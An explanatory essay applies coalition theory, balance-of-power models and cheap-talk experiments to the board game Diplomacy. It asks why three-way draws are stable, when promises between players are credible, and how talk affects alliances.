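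In *Objectives Other Than Winning*, Calhamer writes that he would have preferred a lower winning total, such as 16 or 12 centres, but that threats to throw the game can upset a low target too easily.

A leader can also disarm the threat by retreating. In one game that players discuss in *How often do games draw?*, Turkey reached 16 centres, ran into a stalemate line in 1909 and didn't think a five-way draw was worth the time he had put in. He kept pulling his units back so that the others could safely eliminate Germany, or attack Turkey instead. The Russian player was sure that Germany could no longer give Turkey the centres he needed, even if he tried. RoganJosh agreed that the chance of success was probably above the required 80%. teccles, who played Germany, was fairly certain that the attack was coming, and thought many people in his place would have thrown the game. But Russia refused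 on principle to attack a partner, and the site's moderators made Turkey vote for the draw.

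## Why do three survivors hold together better than two?

When three players are about to share a draw, any two of them could eliminate the third and raise their own shares from 1/3 to 1/2. Yet Nelson counted more three-way draws than two-way ones. Fear of a leader explains some of this, but Playdiplomacy's lesson on endgames describes three-power boards as stable even when no stalemate line blocks anyone's advance. A version of the game in which players can't break their promises helps explain why.

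### With binding deals, no trio would be safe

Suppose A, B and C are dividing a prize worth 1. Any two of them can decide the division, and any deal they make is binding. Equal thirds won't last, because A and B can agree to take half each. C, left with nothing, can offer B 0.6 and keep 0.4, which both prefer. A can then offer C an even split, and so on.

This happens to every division. To be safe from a deal between two players, a division must already give those two the whole prize. If the shares are a, b and c, that means

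a + b ≥ 1, a + c ≥ 1 and b + c ≥ 1

Adding these up gives 2(a + b + c) ≥ 3, so the shares would have to total at least 1.5, but there is only 1 to divide. The core, which is game theorists' term for the set of divisions that no group can improve on, is therefore empty.

In models of war, two states that know each other's strength and can keep their promises always have some agreement that both prefer to fighting. *More Dangerous than Dyads* (Gallop, 2016) shows that this is no longer guaranteed with three states, and that war can then be an equilibrium. This suggests that a third player should make peace harder to keep.

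### Why the weaker partner refuses

The argument holds only if B can trust C's offer. Without binding deals, B must consider what C will do once A is eliminated.

Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin model this question in *Coalition Formation in Political Games* (2006), published in 2008 as *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies*. Their main example is a junta. Each member has a fixed amount of power. Any group with more than half of the total power can permanently expel everyone else, leaving them with nothing, and the survivors share the benefits. The same thing can then happen among the survivors. Everyone looks ahead, and nobody can promise not to attack a partner later.

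If three Diplomacy players hold 13, 11 and 10 centres, and centres measure power, nobody has more than half the power, but any two players can eliminate the third. If the players on 13 and 11 eliminated the player on 10, the player on 13 would be the stronger of the two left and would eliminate the player on 11. The player on 11 foresees this and refuses to join. The player on 10 refuses offers from either of the others for the same reason. Every attack needs the help of a player who would be eliminated next, so nobody attacks.

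Distrust is what keeps this trio together. Two players have no such protection, because the stronger one needs nobody's help to attack.

Wagner (1986), in *The Theory of Games and the Balance of Power*, similarly finds that a greater ability to make binding agreements may make a group of states less stable. He criticises the political scientist William Riker's influential theory of coalitions for assuming that members can enforce their deals.

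### Why the stable sizes are 1, 3 and 7

Acemoglu and his co-authors call a coalition self-enforcing if no smaller group within it both has more than half of the coalition's power and is self-enforcing. The definition refers to itself, so one has to start with a single player and work up to larger groups. The table assumes the players have nearly, but not exactly, equal power.

| Players | Smaller self-enforcing group with more than half the power | Self-enforcing? |
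|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Yes |
| 2 | The stronger player alone | No |
| 3 | None: one player has about 1/3, and pairs don't hold | Yes |
| 4 | Any three players, with about 3/4 | No |
| 5 | Any three players, with about 3/5 | No |
| 6 | The strongest three, with just over 1/2 | No |
| 7 | None: three players have only about 3/7, and groups of four, five or six don't hold | Yes |

Each stable size is twice the previous one plus one, so the next is 15.

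Diplomacy starts with seven players of nearly equal strength. Any four of them have at least 12 of the 22 units, while any three have at most 10. In the model, all seven can therefore leave each other alone. If one player is eliminated anyway, the remaining six can't hold together, and three of them should eliminate the other three in a single step. The number of players doesn't fall gradually through five and four, because a player who expected to be eliminated later wouldn't help with the first attack.

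The small differences in strength affect which group sizes are stable. If all players were exactly equal, a pair would hold because neither member would have more than half. A group of three would then break up, because any two of them would form a stable majority. The same reasoning for larger groups gives stable sizes of 1, 2, 4 and 8. Three players are therefore safe only if no two of them would be safe as a pair. In Diplomacy, two players can be exactly equal, as in a secure 17–17 split.

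Large differences in size also change the result. Suppose four players have 16, 10, 5 and 3 centres. If any of the smaller three is eliminated, the player on 16 has more than the other two combined and can eliminate them both. If the smaller three unite, their 18 centres beat 16, but the player on 10 can then eliminate the other two. Nobody can safely help with any attack, so all four survive. A leader facing several smaller players is a normal Diplomacy endgame, so this may partly explain why draws among four or more players are common, even though four, five or six nearly equal players shouldn't hold together.

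### What happens when the stronger side can lose

In this model the stronger side always wins. Polborn and Polborn keep the same basic structure but make the result of each fight uncertain. Let x, y and z be the strengths of the weakest, middle and strongest players. If the weakest joins the middle player against the strongest and then fights its partner, its chance of ending up with everything is

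(x + y)<sup>α</sup>/((x + y)<sup>α</sup> + z<sup>α</sup>) × x<sup>α</sup>/(x<sup>α</sup> + y<sup>α</sup>)

where a higher α again makes strength count for more. With strengths of 10, 11 and 13 and α = 2, this is 72% × 45%, or about 33%. Polborn and Polborn assume that in peace each player gets a share equal to its power, which for the weakest is 10/34, or 29%. It therefore joins the attack, knowing that its partner will turn on it afterwards. At α = 20 the first fight is almost a sure win, but the second is so hard that the chance falls to 13%, and the weakest player refuses. For these three strengths the switch comes at about α = 9, when a player with 11 beats a player with 10 about 70% of the time. Even a fairly predictable fight can leave enough hope to break up the trio.

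A three-way draw in Diplomacy gives each player an equal share of 33.3%. At α = 2, the weakest player's chance is slightly below that, so it would refuse to give up the draw. But the middle player could accept an offer from the strongest to eliminate the weakest, which would give the middle player a 36% chance (85% × 42%). An equal share therefore gives the weakest player a reason to keep the peace but doesn't protect it from the other two.

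The weakest player's refusal to join an attack may not keep the peace either. Suppose the middle player attacks the strongest without asking anyone. Whoever wins will attack the weakest next, and the weakest would rather face the middle player than the strongest. If α is high enough, the weakest joins the attack, even though it would have rejected the same plan in peacetime. The middle player can predict this, so it has a reason to start the war. This is a serious objection to the argument from distrust because it applies when strength nearly always decides the result, which is the case Acemoglu and his co-authors had in mind.

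In Polborn and Polborn's model, though, every fight immediately removes the losing side, and once fighting starts it continues until one player is left. Conquest in Diplomacy is gradual. An attack may win a centre or two in a year, and the players can still agree to a draw during the attack. The weakest player can help the victim just enough to stop the attacker, without having to pick a final winner.

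Because conquest is gradual, a bystander is also dangerous to the players at war, which is why Birsan thought none of the last three players would dare to start one. Similarly, in models of three-person duels where all three are good shots, a player who removes one opponent becomes the other's target, so all three have reason not to shoot.

Three players can therefore deter each other in two ways that two players cannot, because an attacker has to worry about a partner after a victory or a bystander during the war.

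### Balance of power

Political scientists have asked the same question about states, which also have nobody above them to enforce their agreements. Niou and Ordeshook (1986), in *A Theory of the Balance of Power in International Systems*, assume that leaders want more resources but also want their countries to survive, and that they consider the later contests their actions could lead to. They distinguish two kinds of stability. As Van Belle (1998) defines them in *Balance of Power and System Stability*, a system is stable if every state can guarantee its own survival, and resource-stable if every state can also keep everything it has. Three Diplomacy players who trade centres for years without anyone being eliminated have only the first kind.

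According to Polborn and Polborn in *Conflict and Stability in Anarchic International Systems*, stability in Niou and Ordeshook's (1990) model requires a state that controls exactly half of all resources. In Diplomacy, that is 17 centres, one short of a solo win.

A victim can use this fact to survive. Suppose the players with 13 and 11 centres attack the player with 10, who hands four centres to the player with 13, making the position 17–11–6. The player with 11 has to stop attacking, because further fighting between the two smaller players could give the leader an eighteenth centre. The two smaller players can't safely attack the leader either, since they have only 17 centres between them. These are the same numbers as in Calhamer's postal game, which ended in a three-way draw.

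Wagner, who credits this idea to Robert Powell and Niou, points out that it requires the other attacker to have no chance to respond before the transfer is complete. Otherwise the victim and that attacker will prefer to unite against the one about to gain. Handing over four centres in Diplomacy usually takes more than one turn, so the player on 11 would often have time to make a better offer. Either way the victim survives, because neither attacker can safely let the other take most of the victim's territory. Wagner suggests the dispute between the United States and the Soviet Union over dividing Germany as a possible historical parallel.

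Wagner's model allows stable constant-sum systems of two to five states, and in one well-defined sense three is the most stable number. The more stable distributions of power in the model are unequal. The *Life* article that inspired Calhamer instead predicted peace among several powers of roughly equal strength. Polborn and Polborn's stable trios also need large differences in power.

Geography limits how much of this applies on a map. In *The Geographical Imperatives of the Balance of Power in 3-Country Systems* (Niou and Ordeshook, 1987), only certain countries can act as the balancer that saves a victim, and a central country faces different problems from one at the edge. In Diplomacy, for example, Turkey may want to save England but have no fleet within reach.

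A trio can also fall apart if one member suddenly weakens. Motin (2024) examines three periods in which three powers dominated a region, including China's Three Kingdoms. The two weaker powers usually allied against the strongest, but when one power abruptly declined, the other two had a strong incentive to rush to prey on it. A Diplomacy player who misses a couple of turns can set off the same race, since each neighbour fears the other will get there first.

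### Birsan against Pulsipher

Diplomacy players were debating how many survivors would be stable in 1974, before these models existed. Birsan disputed the common belief that perfect play leads to a seven-way draw. He thought seven experts who cared only about winning, or failing that about stopping anyone else from winning, would keep splitting into unequal camps. Five would eliminate two and end up with six or seven centres each. Three of those five would then eliminate the other two. The last three would most likely stop there, though he thought an occasional two-way draw at 17–17 was possible.

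He also explained why the early victims couldn't save themselves by sending all their units against one attacker and favouring another. Each of the five attackers expected a good chance of dominating the middle game, so none would risk the alliance for a quick gain.

Pulsipher replied that Birsan had offered only assertions. He divided the board into interest groups, meaning players whose survival depends on one another. Austria, Russia and Turkey form an eastern group, and England, France and Germany form a western one. Italy belongs to both or neither. If Austria attacks Turkey, the western powers can invade before the war is over, so no eastern player dares to attack another. The same is true in the west. Pulsipher therefore expected six or seven survivors in two or three groups, and leaned towards seven in three groups, with Italy as its own group.

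Playdiplomacy's lesson describes a real version of this standoff, in which two evenly matched alliances can't make progress and no player dares to betray a partner for fear of the other alliance. According to the lesson, such standoffs are less common than three-way ones.

The stable sizes 1, 3 and 7 partly support both men's views. Seven nearly equal players can hold together, as Pulsipher thought, and once somebody has been eliminated, three is the next stable number, as Birsan thought. But Birsan's stop at five is a problem, because if everyone could already tell which two of the five would be eliminated next, those two would refuse to join the first attack, and the other three wouldn't be strong enough to carry it out alone.

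Birsan's plan can still work if nobody knows who will be next. Each of the five then has a 3/5 chance of reaching a three-way draw, worth

3/5 × 1/3 = 1/5

on average, compared with 1/7 for leaving everyone in the game. Players who think they are good negotiators will rate their chances even higher, although all five can't be right about that.

Pulsipher's account has the advantage of explaining why draws with many survivors may still have only two or three sides. He claimed that drawn games without a stalemate line are virtually always draws among three interest groups. This claim would be stronger evidence if he could identify the groups before the game was over, because almost any list of survivors can be sorted into three groups afterwards.

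His other argument was that a perfect player, who maximises the minimum gain, would take seven seven-way draws over one win and six losses. The two records score the same, so a player's choice between them depends only on their attitude to risk. Similarly, Polborn and Polborn note that a cautious person may prefer a certain 45% of a prize to a 60% chance of all of it. They expect risk aversion to make peace more stable, and it probably does in Diplomacy too, but preferring safety doesn't show that a player is more skilled.

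Maximising the minimum gain doesn't lead to a seven-way draw. The rule works well in a two-player constant-sum game, where whatever hurts one player helps the other, and each can guarantee a certain result by playing correctly. A Diplomacy player can't guarantee a draw, because the other six can unite and eliminate anyone. The minimum gain is therefore 0 whether the player is cautious or bold, so the rule doesn't favour caution. Pulsipher assumed that the other six would accept a draw, which is what he was trying to show.

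Average results can't settle the dispute either. If seven equally good players play many games and change countries each time, each will average 1/7 of a point per game, whether every game is a seven-way draw, a three-way draw or a solo. Hucknall, writing a few years later, expected good players to finish with a three- or four-way draw. He said all his completed games fitted this, even the ones he had won, because his opponents could have stopped him quite late in those games. He admitted that the theory would be difficult to prove.

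### Why true 17–17 draws are rare

Of the 44 games in Nelson's database that got down to two players, 39 ended in a draw. That rate mostly reflects arithmetic rather than the stability of pairs. Once two players own all 34 centres, one of them has at least 18, enough to win, unless the split is exactly 17–17. When one partner outgrew the other, the game had usually ended in a solo before the last small power was eliminated, so most such games are not among the 44. The hard part for a pair is reaching 17–17 without giving either player a chance to win on the way.

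Ledder and Povisils looked for positions in which two players who both want to win and don't trust each other could each hold 17 centres behind an unbreakable line. They found five, not counting minor variations.

| Line | What it separates | Pairs it suits best |
|---|---|---|
| Juggernaut | North from south, with the south holding Portugal and the north Sevastopol | Russia–Turkey, Germany–Italy |
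| Saragossa | North from south, with the south holding Sevastopol and the north Portugal | England–Italy |
| Versailles | West from east | Austria, Turkey or Italy with Germany; Austria or Turkey with England; Austria–France |
| Berlin Wall | West from east, with the west holding Tunis and the east Berlin | England–Russia |
| Stockholm | France from Russia | France–Russia, perhaps only in theory |

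The players don't need to fill their lines with units in advance. They agree to keep out of certain provinces between them, and each stays ready to close the line as soon as the other enters one. On the Versailles line, these empty provinces run from Livonia in the north-east to North Africa in the south-west. The empty zone gives each player time to react to a betrayal, which makes it a good substitute for a binding promise.

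Seven countries make 21 possible pairs. Ledder and Povisils think nine of them can reach a stable position fairly easily. In three others, one partner tends to get good chances for a solo, and another three would have to swap many centres first. The remaining six have no stable position. These are the pairs among England, France and Germany, and the pairs among Austria, Italy and Turkey.

Many of these pairs are natural allies early on. England and France can attack Germany together from the start, but the centres they capture don't give each of them a line to defend. A partner who is useful in the opening is usually too close to be safe at the end. Ledder and Povisils consider only Russia and Turkey an ideal pair throughout the game.

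Even a suitable pair must never give the third player a chance to hand one of them a solo. Norman assumes that the third player would do this to punish the other attacker, because a 17–17 draw is the third player's worst result. Each attacker must therefore be able to defend its centres at every step. Norman sees no point in trying from 17–9–8, since the player on 9 would have to take all eight of the victim's centres without the leader ever getting one. He thinks even 14–12–8 is a poor start.

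In a 1998 tournament game, Norman had 16 centres as England, Turkey had 15 and Italy had 3. By his own reconstruction, Turkey and England could eliminate Italy in one move, with Turkey taking Naples and Rome and England taking Marseilles. Turkey could safely take part because both stalemate lines were already in place. If power depended only on the number of centres, Turkey should have refused, because England's 16 would beat Turkey's 15 once Italy was gone.

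A small power can be hard to remove even when it has only two centres. In a no-press game that Norman played, Germany had 17 centres, Turkey had 15 and France had Spain and Portugal. Turkey needed both French centres but couldn't defend Spain without Marseilles, which belonged to Germany. If Turkey had taken Spain first, France could have helped Germany move a unit there and win the solo. Germany had to let Turkey have Marseilles before they could safely take one French centre each.

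In another of Norman's examples, England and Turkey want to eliminate Germany, which has three centres. If they each try to take some of them, either one can betray the other and use German support to win. Norman proposes that England give Turkey Tunis and then take all three German centres, while Turkey pulls back far enough to leave an empty zone between them. This works because England needs only two moves to finish. If Germany had one or two more centres, Turkey would have to pull back so far that England could win by attacking it together with Germany.

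## What does talk change when promises do not bind?

England and Turkey could hardly carry out a plan as exact as Norman's without discussing it. But a player who means to cheat can discuss the same plan just as warmly, and neither player is bound by it, so talk matters only if the listener has some reason to believe it.

### Why players could ignore every message

Suppose England ignores whatever France writes. France then has no reason to prefer one message to another, so it might as well write at random. If it does, England is right to ignore it. Neither gains by changing only its own behaviour, so this is an equilibrium, which game theorists call babbling. It exists in every game where messages do not directly affect how well the players do, even if both players want exactly the same thing.

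In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) call this outcome absurd when two people share a language and have no reason to lie. Real listeners start with the ordinary meaning of the words, then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

If the two players are pure opponents, though, babbling is the only equilibrium. Crawford (1998) explains why in *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk*. If England could gain by reacting to France's message, France would lose, so France wouldn't send it.

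Most players in a Diplomacy game have interests somewhere between these extremes. Crawford and Joel Sobel modelled this case in 1982. In a simple version with two defenders, France needs an amount of help, t, that is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Only France knows t, because it depends on what Italy has privately promised. England wants to send exactly t and keep its other units at home. France wants slightly more, t + b.

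France can't credibly name an exact amount. If England believed it, France would add b to its true need. If England subtracted b to correct for this, France would add 2b. But France can still be believed if it is vague. Suppose it writes either "a little" or "a lot", depending on whether its need is below or above a cut-off x. England responds with the average need in each case, x/2 or (1 + x)/2. When France needs exactly x, it must like both responses equally, so the amount it wants has to lie halfway between them:

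x + b = (1 + 2x)/4, which gives x = 1/2 − 2b

With b = 0.1, the cut-off is 0.3 and England sends either 0.15 or 0.65. If France needs 0.2, it would like 0.3, but exaggerating would bring 0.65, which is further from 0.3 than 0.15 is. So France tells the truth. The cut-off falls as b grows. At b = 1/4 it reaches zero, and France can no longer tell England anything useful.

### When a promise is worth believing

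Players mostly talk about what they are going to do, and Farrell and Rabin suggest two tests for such statements. A statement is self-committing if the speaker would want to follow through once the listener believed it. It is self-signalling if the speaker would want the listener to believe it only when it was true.

When England and France had to close the gap at the Mid-Atlantic, one of them had to move in while the other supported. France's message "I'll move, you support" passes both tests. If England believes it, France wants to do what it said. If France planned to support instead, it would want England to move, so the lie would only hurt France.

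If each player picked a role at random without talking, their orders would match half the time. One message from France makes a match certain. Sending messages at the same time works less well, because both players may offer to move. If they announce roles at random, and choose again at random without talking when the announcements clash, their orders match three times in four. A second round of announcements raises that to seven in eight.

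Coordination gets harder if the players care who does what. Suppose closing the gap is worth 2 to the player who supports and 1 to the player who moves, and both get 0 if it stays open. Farrell (1987) shows in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* that talk can't bring complete coordination in games like this, even if the conflict is small. In his model, the players cannot tell who should give way, so both follow the same strategy. With these payoffs, they close the gap 44% of the time without talk and 62% of the time after one round of announcements. Further rounds never raise this above 67%, because each player keeps holding out for the better role.

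Draw-size scoring reduces this quarrel, because neither defender loses points by taking the worse role, provided they both survive.

In Rosen's one-turn prisoner's dilemma, B's promise to A to keep their alliance fails both tests. B would rather attack even if A believed the promise, and B wants A to believe it whether or not B plans to attack. So a selfish player in such a game has no reason to believe anything the other promises.

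### Aumann's objection

The stag hunt is the usual example of a game in which a promise passes one test and fails the other. Two hunters, Artemis and Calliope, each choose between hunting a stag together and catching rabbits alone. The table lists Artemis's payoff first, then Calliope's.

| | Calliope hunts stag | Calliope hunts rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| **Artemis hunts stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Artemis hunts rabbits** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

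Both hunting stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting rabbits. The stag is better for both but riskier. If Artemis thinks Calliope will hunt stag with probability p, she should join her only if

9p > 8p + 7(1 − p), which means p > 7/8

Suppose Artemis tries to reassure Calliope by saying "I'll hunt stag". The message is self-committing, because if Calliope believes it, Artemis gets 9 by keeping her word and 8 by breaking it. But Robert Aumann pointed out in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) that Artemis would also say it if she planned to hunt rabbits, because she would get 8 if Calliope hunted stag and only 7 if Calliope also hunted rabbits. Since Artemis would make the promise either way, Aumann concluded that Calliope learns nothing from it, and that even an agreement between them to hunt stag would not be self-enforcing.

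Farrell and Rabin took this argument seriously but still suspected that talk would help a good deal. Farrell had argued earlier that whether it helps depends on when Artemis decides. If she has already chosen rabbits, she has good reason to lie, but if she speaks before choosing, she may expect Calliope to believe her, and then the stag is her best choice. Both views are consistent, so only experiments can show which describes people better.

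### Stopping a leader and trusting an ally

Suppose England and France are the only players holding a line against a leader. If both stay, each gets 1/3. If either leaves, the leader wins and both get 0. A player who plans to leave gets 0 whether or not the partner stays, so gains nothing by falsely promising to stay. Aumann's objection therefore has little force here.

That changes if the line has units to spare. England might then be able to eliminate France, hold the leader off alone and raise its own share to 1/2. To do so, it needs France to leave its centres undefended. This gives England a strong reason to promise peace even if it plans to attack, so its promise is much less believable.

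Two allies who have eliminated everyone else and split the board 17–17 have even less reason to trust each other. Whatever one gains, the other loses, so their promises are worthless.

| Promise | Would the speaker keep it if believed? | Would a player who planned to break it gain by making it? |
|---|---|---|
| "I'll move, you support", to a fellow defender | Yes | No |
| "I'll stay on the line", when the leader wins if anyone leaves | Yes | No |
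| "I'll stay on the line", when it has units to spare | Only if a stab looks too risky | Yes |
| "I won't take an eighteenth centre", to the last ally | No | Yes |

Talk should therefore help players stop a leader more than it helps two allies trust each other to the end. A stopping coalition may need several turns to close a defensive line, and one mismatch in its orders can make the defense fail. If the defenders match their orders nine times in ten, they get through four turns without a mistake 66% of the time. If talk raises the match rate to 99 in 100, that figure rises to 96%. The game then usually ends in a draw shared by every player whose units the coalition needed.

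This would produce more draws with press than without, which matches the game records, though the theory doesn't predict the size of the gap or that every extra draw will be a large one. Allies can use messages to plan a clean attack on a partner, and the target can use them to call for help. A leader can also send messages, as Birsan's did when he truthfully warned the small players about their big ally's plans, and he had a good reason to tell them the truth.

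### When each side fears the other

Partners behind a line may attack each other only because each fears the other is about to attack. Baliga and Sjöström's *Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004) shows how such fear can spread and how talk can stop it. In their model, two governments decide at the same time whether to build new weapons. Each knows its own cost of building but not the other's.

Suppose the costs are spread evenly between 0 and 8. A government that stays unarmed while its rival arms loses 10, and one that arms alone gains 0.4. If a government thinks its rival will arm with probability p, it should arm when its cost is below

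0.4(1 − p) + 10p

The 5% of governments with a cost of arming below 0.4 arm whatever the rival does. The other 95% would be happiest if neither side armed. But a 5% chance of facing one of the governments that always arm makes arming worthwhile for any government with a cost below 0.88, which is 11% of them. An 11% chance of facing an armed rival then makes arming worthwhile for 18%, and the share climbs through 27%, 37%, 50%, 65% and 82% until everyone arms.

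Now let each government announce "hawk" or "dove" before deciding. It would seem that everyone should say "dove", since everyone wants an unarmed rival. Baliga and Sjöström find an equilibrium in which some don't. With the numbers above, it works like this:

| Cost of arming | Share of governments | Announcement | After two "doves" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.5 | 19% | "Dove" | Arms |
| 1.5 to 2.9 | 17% | "Hawk" | Doesn't arise |
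| Above 2.9 | 64% | "Dove" | Stays unarmed |

If both governments say "hawk", neither arms, but if one says "hawk" and the other says "dove", both arm. Moderately aggressive governments say "hawk" because they care most about doing the same as their rival, and saying "hawk" guarantees that they will. The most aggressive governments say "dove" so that they can arm against a rival that trusts them.

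When both governments say "dove", each still faces a 23% chance that its rival will arm, but a government with a high cost of arming would rather take that risk than arm. Governments with intermediate costs, whose fear spread the arms race from the most aggressive governments to everyone else when there was no talk, have now identified themselves by saying "hawk". Talk therefore raises the chance that both sides stay unarmed from zero to 44%. That chance is about 84% if only 0.15% of governments are committed aggressors, and it approaches certainty as their share falls towards zero.

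In Diplomacy, an aggressor can sound exactly like a friend. Baliga and Sjöström give the example of the 1935 naval accord, in which Hitler agreed to limit the German fleet to 35% of the British fleet without intending to keep his word. They also say that talk is useless if both sides are known to prefer attacking whatever the other does. A large advantage from striking first can create that situation, and a surprise stab in Diplomacy often gives such an advantage.

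Acharya and Ramsay (2013), in *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, reach a gloomier result by changing what the two sides don't know. In their model, both countries are unsure how much current military technology favours the attacker. This affects both of them, since they are in a prisoner's dilemma if the technology favours attack and a stag hunt if it favours defence. Each country gets a slightly inaccurate estimate of the attacker's advantage.

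Suppose the stag hunt has Aumann's payoffs, so cooperating is worthwhile only for a country that is at least 7/8 sure the other will cooperate. Suppose also that both countries cooperate whenever their reading is above some cut-off. A country whose reading falls exactly on the cut-off thinks its rival's reading is equally likely to be above or below it, so it sees only a 1/2 chance that the rival will cooperate, and it defects. The same argument rules out every higher cut-off, so both countries defect even when each is certain that they are in a stag hunt and that the other is certain of it.

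Talk often doesn't help the countries cooperate. A country just below the cut-off still wants its rival to cooperate, so it sends whichever message makes that most likely. Acharya and Ramsay prove that talk changes nothing in two versions of the game if only one country can speak and has a limited list of messages. If both can speak and each has two messages, they still never cooperate, as long as cooperating with a trusting partner is only slightly better than exploiting it.

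The researchers couldn't extend the proof to every kind of talk, and they describe the exceptions. Countries can cooperate without any talk if cooperation is the less risky choice. Talk can also make cooperation possible in some cases where a defector wants the other side to defect too, because a defector then has no reason to promise peace. Aumann's objection also depends on which choice a defector wants the other side to make.

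In most Diplomacy endgames, players can see the whole board but not each other's intentions, which is closer to Baliga and Sjöström's model. But players can also read the same board differently. RoganJosh and teccles disagreed about whether messages make it safer or riskier to cut a partner out of a draw. A defender who doesn't know which view a partner holds has some of the doubts that Acharya and Ramsay describe.

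Failed talk may also leave players worse off than before. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) models peace messages that require the sender to give something up. In the model, these messages make conflicts less likely to start, but if leaks create a public record of a failed reconciliation, the conflicts that do start last longer. Diplomacy players can create such a record by forwarding a broken promise to everyone else, though the model's results may not carry over to messages that require no such sacrifice.

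### Experiments with two players

Cooper, DeJong and colleagues tested these ideas in *Communication in Coordination Games* (1992) by paying people to play 22 rounds of a coordination game. The cautious choice always earned 800, while the cooperative choice earned 1,000 if both players made it and nothing otherwise. In the last 11 rounds, both players cooperated 0% of the time without messages, 53% when one player could announce a plan and 90% when both could.

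Nobody in that game has a reason to lie, since a cautious player gets 800 whatever the other player does. The game therefore resembles a stopping coalition with no units to spare, and Aumann's objection doesn't apply. Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, compared it with a new version where the objection does apply. There, a cautious player got 900 if the other cooperated and 700 if not.

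The researchers ran both games at the University of Manchester with 160 people, who each played ten rounds against different opponents. In the sessions with talk, both players first completed the sentence "I intend to choose". In both games, most said they would cooperate. When both players said so, over 96% of choices in the original game were cooperative, but fewer than half were in the new game.

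In the new game, talk also raised the share of pairs in which only one player cooperated, from 27% to 47%. This would be a serious problem for a stopping coalition, because an agreement that only some members keep can let the leader win as easily as no agreement.

In *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, Charness (2000) found nearly the opposite. He recruited 252 people in Barcelona for ten-round sessions with changing partners. In most sessions, one player in each pair marked an intended choice on a slip of paper, which the experimenters passed to the other. He used three stag hunts, in which cooperating was the better choice only if the other player was likely enough to cooperate. The required probability ranged from 2/3 to 7/8. Both players cooperated 86% of the time with a message and 16% without one. Raising the required probability made almost no difference to the results with messages.

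The table shows how often both players cooperated in each game.

| Experiment | No talk | One player talks | Both talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper and colleagues, cautious choice always pays 800 | 0% | 53% | 90% |
| Clark and colleagues, same payoffs | 2% | – | 70% |
| Charness, same payoffs | – | 72% | – |
| Clark and colleagues, cautious choice pays 700 or 900 | 5.5% | – | 18.5% |
| Charness, same payoffs | – | 84% | – |
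| Charness, his own stag hunts | 16% | 86% | – |
| Charness, prisoner's dilemma | – | 2% | – |

With identical payoffs, talk led to cooperation 18.5% of the time in Manchester and 84% in Barcelona. Charness suggests that people may find two simultaneous messages harder to interpret than one, that they may trust handwriting more than a computer message, or that the two groups of students expected different things of each other. He couldn't tell which was right. *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?* (Ellingsen and Östling, 2009) gives some theoretical support to the first explanation. In its model of inexperienced players, letting both sides talk improves payoffs in some games and reduces them in others.

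Charness also tested Farrell's point about timing. When players had to choose before writing their message, and everyone knew it, both cooperated only 38% of the time. Results varied widely between groups of six, with two groups cooperating almost always and two soon stopping altogether. In Diplomacy, players talk before they write their orders, which is the more favourable sequence. But a player planning a stab may have decided on it several turns earlier, and the listener can't tell whether that has happened.

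The prisoner's dilemma results are the clearest evidence that people don't keep promises just because they wrote them down. Players promised to cooperate in 71 of 90 rounds but did so in only 7 of those 71. Their partners weren't fooled and cooperated just 6 times. But Farrell and Rabin cite evidence that people playing for moderate stakes often prefer to cooperate if the other person does, which turns the dilemma into a coordination game. Charness also notes that richer, more personal communication tends to work better than a single written line, and Diplomacy players may talk for half an hour.

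### Bargaining with three or more players

None of these pairs had to decide whom to leave out. Kalisch, Milnor, Nash and Nering studied that choice in *Some Experimental n-Person Games* (1954), one of the earliest experiments on coalitions. Small groups bargained aloud over games in which each coalition was worth a fixed sum. Players often rushed to form a pair and split its winnings evenly, and larger coalitions usually grew out of smaller ones. The more talkative players got into coalitions more often, but an umpire enforced the deals, so players did not have to fear that a partner would cheat afterwards.

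A majority vote protects a deal in a similar way. In *Communication in Multilateral Bargaining* (2014), Agranov and Tergiman studied groups in which one member proposes how to divide a sum and a majority must approve the division. Without talk, proposers in such experiments usually keep less than theory predicts, but they kept more when members could chat before the proposal. Members who feared being left out competed for a place by offering to accept less. Baranski and Kagel also found that talk strengthened the proposer in *Communication in Legislative Bargaining* (2015).

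This fits the idea that talk narrows the winning group when a vote enforces the division. A proposer needs only a majority, and private messages reveal who will vote yes for the smallest share. But the larger share for proposers mainly shows that talk let them offer less for each vote, which they could do without leaving out any more people.

When two Diplomacy players plan to attack a third, the weaker attacker may offer to accept less but can't rely on getting even that, because the stronger ally may attack them next. The intended victim has a strong reason to point this out beforehand, and the warning is believable because the weaker attacker can check it against the board. If the warning works, all three survive, so talking has added a player to the winning group.

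Nash, Nagel, Ockenfels and Selten come closer to this situation in *The Agencies Method for Coalition Formation in Experimental Games* (2012). In each of many rounds, three players bargained by handing their power to one another, and whoever received it divided the coalition's winnings and was free to keep most of them. Greedy players tended to lose the others' support in later rounds. Over the whole session, an equal three-way split fit the results of about 80% of the groups better than the main theories based on bargaining strength did. Three people can therefore share fairly evenly even when partners are free to be selfish. The experiment doesn't show that talk caused the sharing, because players bargained by transferring power and could punish each other in the next round.

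These experiments also differed in the number of players, the payoffs, the kind of messages and whether the same people met again, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of enforcement. A direct test would have groups play the same three-player game under four conditions: with and without talk, each with and without an enforced division. If the theory is right, talk should reduce the number of people who share the prize when the division is enforced and increase it when partners can still betray each other. Betrayal would also have to be able to unfold gradually, as it can in Diplomacy, so that a bystander has time to hear about an attack and respond.

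## Which of the many equilibria do players settle on?

Talk can help players carry out a plan, but they first have to settle on the same one. In Rosen's repeated three-player game, they can settle on an alliance between any two players or on a standoff in which everyone attacks everyone else. The payoffs don't favour any pair, so something else has to guide the choice.

### Outcomes that stand out

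A focal point is an outcome that players expect each other to choose because it stands out. The economist Thomas Schelling made the idea famous in 1960 with the problem of two friends who have lost each other in New York City and must guess where to meet.

An outcome can stand out because it is the only one of its kind. *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two strangers each pick a colour. Each gets 12 points if both pick yellow, both pick blue or both pick green, 10 points if both pick red, and nothing if their colours differ. If both try for 12 points, they must choose among three colours that look equally good, so they match only one time in three and average 4 points each. Both should therefore pick red, which is worth slightly less but is the only colour with its payoff.

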